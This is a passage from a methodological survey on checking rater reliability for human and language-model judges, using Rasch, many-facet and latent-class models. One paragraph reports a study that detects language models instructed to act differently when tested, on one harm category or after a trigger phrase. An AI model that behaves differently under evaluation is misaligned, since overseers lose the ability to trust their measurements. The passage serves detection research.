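The count in the middle row would vary by about 7 cases by chance, so a gap of 37 rules the model out. Checking the number of yes votes per rater would not reveal this misfit, because every rater says yes half the time in both the data and the model.

Han and colleagues found that the Dawid-Skene model predicted too many cases with a middling number of yes votes on the crowd workers' labels, while the model with difficulty, discrimination and guessing predicted too few. The models with difficulty but no guessing came closer than either.

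Analysts can also compare how often whole answer patterns occur with how often the model predicts them. In *Evaluation of detection methods for Echinococcus multilocularis in wild canids* (2026), a study of tests for a tapeworm, researchers calculated the expected frequency of each combination of test results and treated standardized residuals beyond ±2 as possible misfit. The same check could reveal two raters who both say yes more often than the model predicts.

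### Seventeen model judges and eight people

Cong and colleagues used residuals to ask whether people and language models struggle with the same cases. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance on a five-point scale. The researchers had 17 open-weight language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries in the same way. They then fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings.

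They define *residual hardness* as the average absolute residual for one summary on one criterion. Suppose the model predicts ratings of 4.0, 3.5 and 4.5 from three raters, who actually give 5, 2 and 5. The residuals are 1, −1.5 and 0.5, so residual hardness is 1.0.

People and models agreed moderately about quality but hardly at all about residual hardness. These are the rank correlations, with hardness measured separately for each of the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion:

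| Groups compared | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight people and the seven largest models | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Three experts and the seven largest models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The expert-only comparison tests whether crowd workers or very small models caused the low agreement. Excluding them nearly doubled agreement on quality but did not improve agreement on residual hardness. For the full groups, averaging over a summary's four criteria raised the correlation for hardness only to 0.18. The correlation also stayed low when Cong and colleagues removed raters with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5, fitted people and models together, or allowed raters to be stricter on some criteria than on others.

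The groups differed most on two criteria. Cong and colleagues called a combination "hard" for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's overall median:

| Criterion | Hard for models | Hard for people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 74.7% | 50.8% | +23.9 |
| Coherence | 34.8% | 57.3% | −22.5 |
| Relevance | 41.6% | 43.0% | −1.4 |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% | −0.1 |

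A summary is consistent if the article supports its claims. The gap for consistency was 26.2 points in the expert-only comparison. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against an article is hard for language models, while people apply more varied standards to coherence.

It makes sense not to call residual hardness "difficulty", because input difficulty is a parameter of the model, while residual hardness is whatever remains after the fit. It can come from disagreement between raters, a badly fitting model or something the model leaves out. These summaries also have no answer key, so nobody knows which ratings were mistakes.

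Residual hardness can be high even when a case is easy to rate. Suppose a fluent, relevant summary contains one glaring false claim. Its overall quality may predict a 4 for consistency, but every rater spots the error and gives a 2. Such cases may account for part of the consistency gap. Among people, residual hardness closely tracked disagreement; its rank correlations with a weighted measure of agreement were between −0.83 and −0.87. Among models, the correlations were only −0.37 to −0.62, so more of their large residuals may come from cases on which they agreed. Calculating Q3 between the models on consistency would help to test this.

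Residuals also shrink near the ends of a scale. On a three-point scale with thresholds at −1 and +1, the average absolute residual is 0.42 when the net value is 0 and 0.22 when it is 3, even if the model is exactly right. Cong and colleagues did not standardize the residuals, so a group that gives nearly everything a top score on a criterion will have small residuals and seem to find that criterion easy.

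Noise also lowers the correlations. A summary's quality is estimated from 32 human ratings, but each value of residual hardness is estimated from only eight, or three in the expert-only comparison. Cong and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.95 for quality but none for hardness. Suppose, for illustration, that the reliability of hardness were 0.4 for people and 0.6 for models. Even if the two groups' underlying values agreed perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.49. The actual correlation of 0.09 would still be low, but the contrast with quality would be less stark.

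A simple classifier could partly predict which cases were hard for models and easy for people, using features such as the length of the article and summary and the number of digits in the summary. It ranked such a case above one of the other cases 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to sort cases reliably, but it could help decide which ones people should check first.

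### A wrong model can fit well

Suppose three raters judge whether explanations are correct, and each is right 80% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 are versions of the same language model and share most of their errors, so they agree on 90% of cases. Rater 3 makes errors independently of them, so it agrees with each on 68%. Half of the explanations are correct, and the raters err equally often on correct and incorrect ones.

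The Dawid-Skene model assumes that all three err independently. Using d = 2 × accuracy − 1 as before, the agreement rates give d₁ × d₂ = 0.8 and d₁ × d₃ = d₂ × d₃ = 0.36. The solution is:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% |

The model reproduces all three agreement rates exactly, and in this symmetric case those rates determine the frequency of every answer pattern. All the residuals are therefore zero, and every posterior predictive check on these patterns will pass, even though the model overrates the two raters who share errors and underrates the independent one. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the general solution for three medical tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

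Adding raters does not necessarily solve the problem. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed that with few tests, models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit almost equally well and still give different error rates. Known answers are a better remedy. According to the US National Institutes of Health, their later work found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to these assumptions. In the example, the model predicts that raters 1 and 2 would each get 47 or 48 of 50 known cases right, but they would get only about 40.

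### Extra parameters can absorb the fault

A more flexible model can fit better because one of its parameters absorbs a rater's fault. If a rater guesses on inputs where the Rasch model predicts 27% or 73% correct verdicts, the rater's infit is 1.54, which signals misfit. If we give each rater a slope, this rater's slope will be close to zero, the predicted accuracy will be 50% everywhere and infit will be 1. The rater is still guessing, but the evidence is now in the slope instead of the residuals. Analysts who add slopes therefore have to inspect them as well as the fit. A bias that every rater shares is absorbed into the quality estimates and doesn't show up in the residuals.

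Even a simple model can absorb some faults. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this with a *person-fit statistic*, which measures how improbable one respondent's whole set of answers is. The statistic, l_z, adds up the log probabilities of the answers, subtracts the total expected at that respondent's ability and divides by the standard deviation. Strongly negative values indicate an unusual pattern of answers.

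The respondents were language models answering 196 harmful requests, and a refusal counted as a right answer. The researchers told some models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every request, only to the kind of harm the model handled worst, or only to requests with a trigger phrase. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 10% of normal models.

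| When the model became more cautious | Flagged by l_z | Shift in estimated ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| On every request | 35% | 1.69 (median) |
| On its worst kind of harm | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| After a trigger phrase | 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 |

When a model became more cautious about everything, its answers looked like those of a naturally cautious model, so most of the change showed up in its ability estimate. Comparing this estimate with an earlier one from the same model caught 84% of these cases with only 40 requests.

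A rater who becomes harsher only on heat maps will produce unusual residuals, but one who becomes harsher on everything will mostly get a higher severity estimate. To detect that overall shift, researchers need an earlier severity estimate for the same rater on the same scale.

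## Checking whether raters use the scale in the same way

The many-facet model corrects for a rater's severity by applying one number to everything the rater scores. This works only if the rater uses the categories as intended, is equally harsh on every criterion and kind of explanation, and does not change over time. Analysts can test each assumption.

### Thresholds in the wrong order

Each threshold marks the point at which two neighboring ratings are equally likely, so one would expect the step from 2 to 3 to need higher quality than the step from 1 to 2. As *Rating Scales, Disordering and Inferential Falsification* points out, nothing in the model forces the estimates into this order. Suppose a three-point scale has a threshold of +1 between 1 and 2, and a threshold of −1 between 2 and 3:

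| Net value (quality minus severity and criterion difficulty) | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 2.0 |
| +1 | 11% | 11% | 79% | 2.7 |

A 2 is never the most likely rating, whatever the explanation's quality. In *Measuring Coping in Parents of Children with Disabilities*, parents rated ways of coping in four categories, and "moderately helpful" was also never the most likely answer. Merging it with "minimally helpful" improved the order of the thresholds.

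Psychometricians disagree about whether disordered thresholds are a fault. *ordered categories disordered thresholds* (2014) describes David Andrich's argument that they are, with the example of a judge who grades essays as Fail, Marginal, Pass, Credit or Distinguished. A judge choosing between Credit and Distinguished should already be sure the essay is better than a Pass, so the thresholds have a natural order. *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) showed that if the data fit the model, the categories are in order even when the thresholds are not. Disordered thresholds only reflect how many responses fall in each category.

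The expected rating in the table rises with quality throughout, which supports Adams and his co-authors. Disorder therefore does little harm if researchers only want to rank explanations. It matters more if they read a 2 as "middling", because middling explanations mostly get 1s and 3s.

The usual remedy for disordered thresholds is to merge categories. In *DRIVE-T* (2025), a study of ratings of data visualizations, the top two of five thresholds were reversed, at 0.88 and 0.83 logits. The researchers merged the two lowest and the two highest categories, leaving four, although a reversal of 0.05 logits could easily be chance. *Method of successive dichotomizations* argues against merging categories to force the thresholds into order, because this makes the data fit the expectation without showing whether the ratings or the model was at fault. Tennant and Küçükdeveci (2023), in *Application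 of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice*, add that overlapping criteria can cause disordered thresholds, so it makes sense to check for overlap before merging.

Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds in language models' ratings of hate speech. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. Nine questions had five possible answers, and the tenth, whether the comment was hate speech, had three. The thresholds were in order for the questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and whether the comment attacked or defended a group. The questions about insult and status each had one reversed step. The thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no general order.

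Yet the models agreed well on some of these questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanization, but only 0.547 for genocide. Thresholds can be disordered even when agreement is good. If every model answers "strongly disagree" for most comments and "strongly agree" for a few obvious calls to violence, the models agree closely but rarely use the categories in between.

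The problem probably comes more from the five-point format than from the language models. The dataset's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two answers because its thresholds did not work for human raters, and their final scale also has only two answers for violence and dehumanization. A rubric for explanations may have the same problem. "Names the feature that decided the outcome" is close to a yes-or-no question, so offering five answers adds little.

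### Harsh only on long explanations

*Differential rater functioning* means that a rater's severity depends on the criterion or on the kind of case. To test for it, analysts add an interaction term to the many-facet model:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = explanation quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold_k − extra severity of this rater for this group

The group can be a single criterion or a set of explanations, such as long ones or heat maps. A positive value means the rater is harsher on that group than elsewhere.

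Suppose a rater accepts or rejects 50 short and 50 long explanations, all with a quality of 1. The rater's severity is 0 for short explanations and 1.5 for long ones. If the model has only one severity for this rater, its best estimate is 0.78:

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's actual chance of accepting | 73% | 38% |
| Chance according to a model with one severity | 55% | 55% |

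The rater's infit and outfit would both be about 1, because the extra acceptances of short explanations balance the missing acceptances of long ones. The problem shows up in the interaction term, which gives the rater an average severity of 0.75, with an adjustment of −0.75 for short explanations and +0.75 for long ones. If one method produces short explanations and an equally good one produces long ones, this rater's verdicts alone would make the second method look 1.5 logits worse.

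The standard error of the 1.5-logit difference is about 0.43 with 50 verdicts of each kind, so the effect is clear. With 10 of each, the standard error is about 0.97, and the same effect would not be significant.

Severity can also vary with quality. Sunkavalli tested this in a preregistered audit of 12 language models as essay graders. On 977 Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest. Errors in the human scores explain part of this apparent avoidance of the ends of the scale. The top fifth includes essays that people had overrated, and any accurate grader would look harsh on those.

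To remove the artifact, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by quality using one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other's. The models still compressed the scale on two sets, but they did not compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth. When a model compresses the scale, subtracting a single severity value from its scores leaves weak essays overrated and strong ones underrated.

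### Placing language models on a human scale

If every rater is equally harsh on long explanations, the interaction terms are all zero and the harshness lowers the model's estimates of those explanations' quality. A panel of language models could share such a bias. Comparing the panel's ratings with people's can reveal it, as long as both are on the same scale.

To put language models and human raters on one scale, analysts fix explanation quality and criterion difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimate only the language models' severities and thresholds. The log-odds that a rater accepts an explanation equal its quality minus the criterion's difficulty and the rater's severity. If an explanation has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and a language model accepts the explanation 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so the model's severity is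 about −1.

Sachdeva and Boudol took their human values from data that Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues describe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. In that study, 11,143 crowd workers in the United States each rated 26 comments. Six of these came from a small reference set, which helped connect workers who otherwise saw different comments. The 70 reference comments that Sachdeva and Boudol used had more than 200 human annotations each.

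All nine language models flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person. Their severities on this scale ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing a more hateful category over the one below it were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. More capable models tended to flag comments less readily, which brought them closer to people.

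Fixing the human values also fixes the unit of the scale, which can distort these severities. Suppose a language model has the same severity as the average person but a slope of 2. It accepts an explanation of quality 1 about 88% of the time, so on the human scale it looks 1 logit too lenient. With explanations of quality −1, it would look 1 logit too harsh. Steeper slopes are plausible here because the language models agreed with each other more closely than people did on nine of the ten questions.

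### When a criterion means different things

Fixed values are more misleading if people and language models interpret a criterion differently. Suppose people call an explanation complete if it covers the reasons that mattered, while a language model rewards length. Explanation A is short and has a human quality of 1, and B is long and has a human quality of −1:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
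|---|---|---|
| Average person accepts | 73% | 27% |
| Language model accepts | 27% | 73% |

The language model ranks the explanations backwards, but the best estimate of its severity is 0, the same as the average person's. The fault would be visible in the residuals, with an infit of about 2.1. If the language model misreads only one of several criteria, its infit over all its ratings may look normal, and an interaction term for that criterion is a better test.

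Sachdeva and Boudol found some differences of this kind between language models and people. A scale fitted to the language models' ratings alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the questions' positions differed more between the two scales. Compared with people, the language models were relatively likely to call a comment hate speech and relatively unlikely to call it dehumanizing.

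The interaction terms showed the same pattern. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 had significant terms, while chance would produce no more than about nine. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less likely to report dehumanization, violence or genocide, so a single severity for each model averages opposite tendencies. For example, 65.2% of people rated a profane demand that an immigrant learn the language as dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models interpret the severe questions literally but apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language near the name of a group.

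They also used the larger set of comments to test whether the models rated differently depending on which of 14 groups a comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had significant terms. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The less capable models flagged comments about Black people more readily than expected, while the more capable ones generally flagged them less readily.

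These results do not show who is biased, because the human values are only a reference. If the crowd workers had underrated hostility toward Muslims, a language model that judged those comments correctly would look oversensitive.

Fixing each item's quality at its human estimate is easier to defend when human and language model estimates are highly correlated. For the news summaries that Cong and colleagues studied, the correlation was only 0.37, or about 0.41 after correcting for measurement error with the reliabilities they report. Fixing the summaries' quality at the human estimates would therefore put the language models' ratings on a scale that mostly doesn't match their own.

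These severities and group effects come from hate speech comments and may not hold for explanations. Researchers could apply the same method to explanations if they had a reference set that many people had rated. They could then test whether a language model's severity relative to people is greater for heat maps than for sentences, or for accuracy than for clarity. They could start with the counterfactual explanations that Liedeker and colleagues collected, but each has about 24 sets of ratings instead of more than 200 annotations, so the standard errors would be roughly three times as large.

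### Changes in order, time and version

Sachdeva and Boudol also asked the questions in reverse order, beginning with genocide and ending with sentiment. Most models became stricter, but the change was significant only for the four with the lowest capability scores. For those four, the odds of choosing a more hateful category fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 reduces a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighboring categories to 35%. The equivalent test for a rubric is to reverse the order of the criteria.

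Human raters can change how they score during a session. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes an extension of the many-facet model that lets a rater's severity fluctuate at random. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* instead gives each rater a severity for each period that depends on the previous period's severity. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, the score for one case can also depend on the quality of the previous case, since a decent explanation may look poor right after an excellent one. A language model that gets each explanation in a separate request has no previous case, but this effect could appear if one prompt contains several explanations.

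Language models can also change abruptly when a company replaces one version with another. Sunkavalli's audit compared five pairs of versions on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of version | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
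| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement with people (measured by a weighted kappa) does not. The prediction was wrong, since agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. Updates did not consistently make models harsher or more lenient, even within the Claude Sonnet family.

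A team that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a study could mistake the 133-point drop in scores for a real decline in quality. To prevent this, researchers can have both versions score the same small set of essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. A fixed set of explanations would work the same way.

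Human-scored essays can also help correct a model's severity. With 100 of them, subtracting each model's average offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreement about individual essays, which a single severity correction cannot fix. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

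A correction for rater severity may stop being accurate when the instructions change. Rewording a Portuguese rubric left the models' order of severity nearly the same, but rewording an English one changed it considerably. On some of the Brazilian essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate scores moved severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A team that revises its rubric for explanations should therefore measure severity again.

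### One impression across all criteria

A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's general impression influences the scores on every criterion. A rater who enjoys an explanation's style may also mark it up for accuracy. To measure the effect, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet model and correlated each rater's residuals across criteria. If a rater scores one essay higher than predicted on all five criteria and another essay lower on all five, the correlations will be high.

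In the registered comparison, the average correlation was 0.264 for the language models and 0.148 for trained human raters. The registered threshold was a difference of 0.10, which the models exceeded by only 0.016. But the models had scored Brazilian essays and the people English ones, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the models score two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the people, and fitted everyone together:

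| English essays | Language models (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. The second comparison may be unfair to the human raters because it included 11 language models and two people, so the models largely determined each essay's estimated quality. A person who rightly thought an essay better than the models did would score it higher than predicted on every criterion, and this would count as halo. When Sunkavalli fitted the human raters' scores without the models, their correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26.

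There is stronger evidence for the remedy, scoring each criterion in a separate request, than for the comparison with people. When six of the cheaper language models scored criteria this way, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. Scoring the clarity and accuracy of explanations in separate requests would also be a sensible precaution.

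*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* can represent halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence their scores on every criterion. It gives each rater an adjustment for each case (here, an explanation), which raises or lowers that rater's scores on all criteria together. The spread of these adjustments shows how much a rater's severity varies from case to case. Each rater has to score several criteria per explanation, because the adjustment can't be distinguished from chance with only one score.

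### Raters with different ideas of quality

Interaction terms assume that all raters judge the same quality, though some are harsher in certain cases. But raters sometimes judge different qualities. Suppose engineers value technical detail and patients value plain language, so engineers rate explanation A one logit above explanation B and patients rate it one logit below. The overall score will then favor A if the panel has more engineers and B if it has more patients, so it mostly depends on who was on the panel.

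Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, used a model that sorts raters into clusters and gives each cluster its own scale. The probability that a rater says yes is:

P(yes) = Φ(rater's slope × position on the cluster's scale − rater's threshold)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic curve. Each rater belongs to one cluster, and the model estimates the number of clusters from the data.

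Ten people judged whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. The number of comments each person called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. They unanimously judged 5.2% of the comments racist and 23.8% not racist. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, which is low by the usual standards.

The model grouped the raters into two clusters, one of six and one of four, each with its own scale. Comments' positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.60. If those positions follow bell curves, about 30% of comments would be above average on one scale and below average on the other. The clusters disagreed most about comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility.

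Raters in the same cluster could still differ greatly in severity. Two members of the larger cluster had the same slope of 1.47, but their thresholds were 2.03 and 0.03. The first would call an average comment on their shared scale "racist" about 2% of the time, and the second about 49%. A many-facet model could correct for this difference in severity, but not for the difference between the clusters.

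Cucco and colleagues conclude that a single scale is not enough. The model could have put all ten raters in one cluster but did not, which supports this conclusion. But the fit comparison they report is between two correlated scales and two uncorrelated ones. Comparing how well one scale and two scales predict left-out ratings would provide stronger evidence. The ten raters also had similar backgrounds, so the study does not show which kinds of people hold which view.

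Raters can form a cluster because they share a legitimate point of view or because they misread the instructions in the same way. Researchers who find clusters should therefore ask some members of each why they gave their scores. If the reasons reflect different needs, as with engineers and patients, each group should get its own ranking of the explanations. The model sets the average of each group's scale to zero, so the scores cannot show which group finds the explanations better overall.
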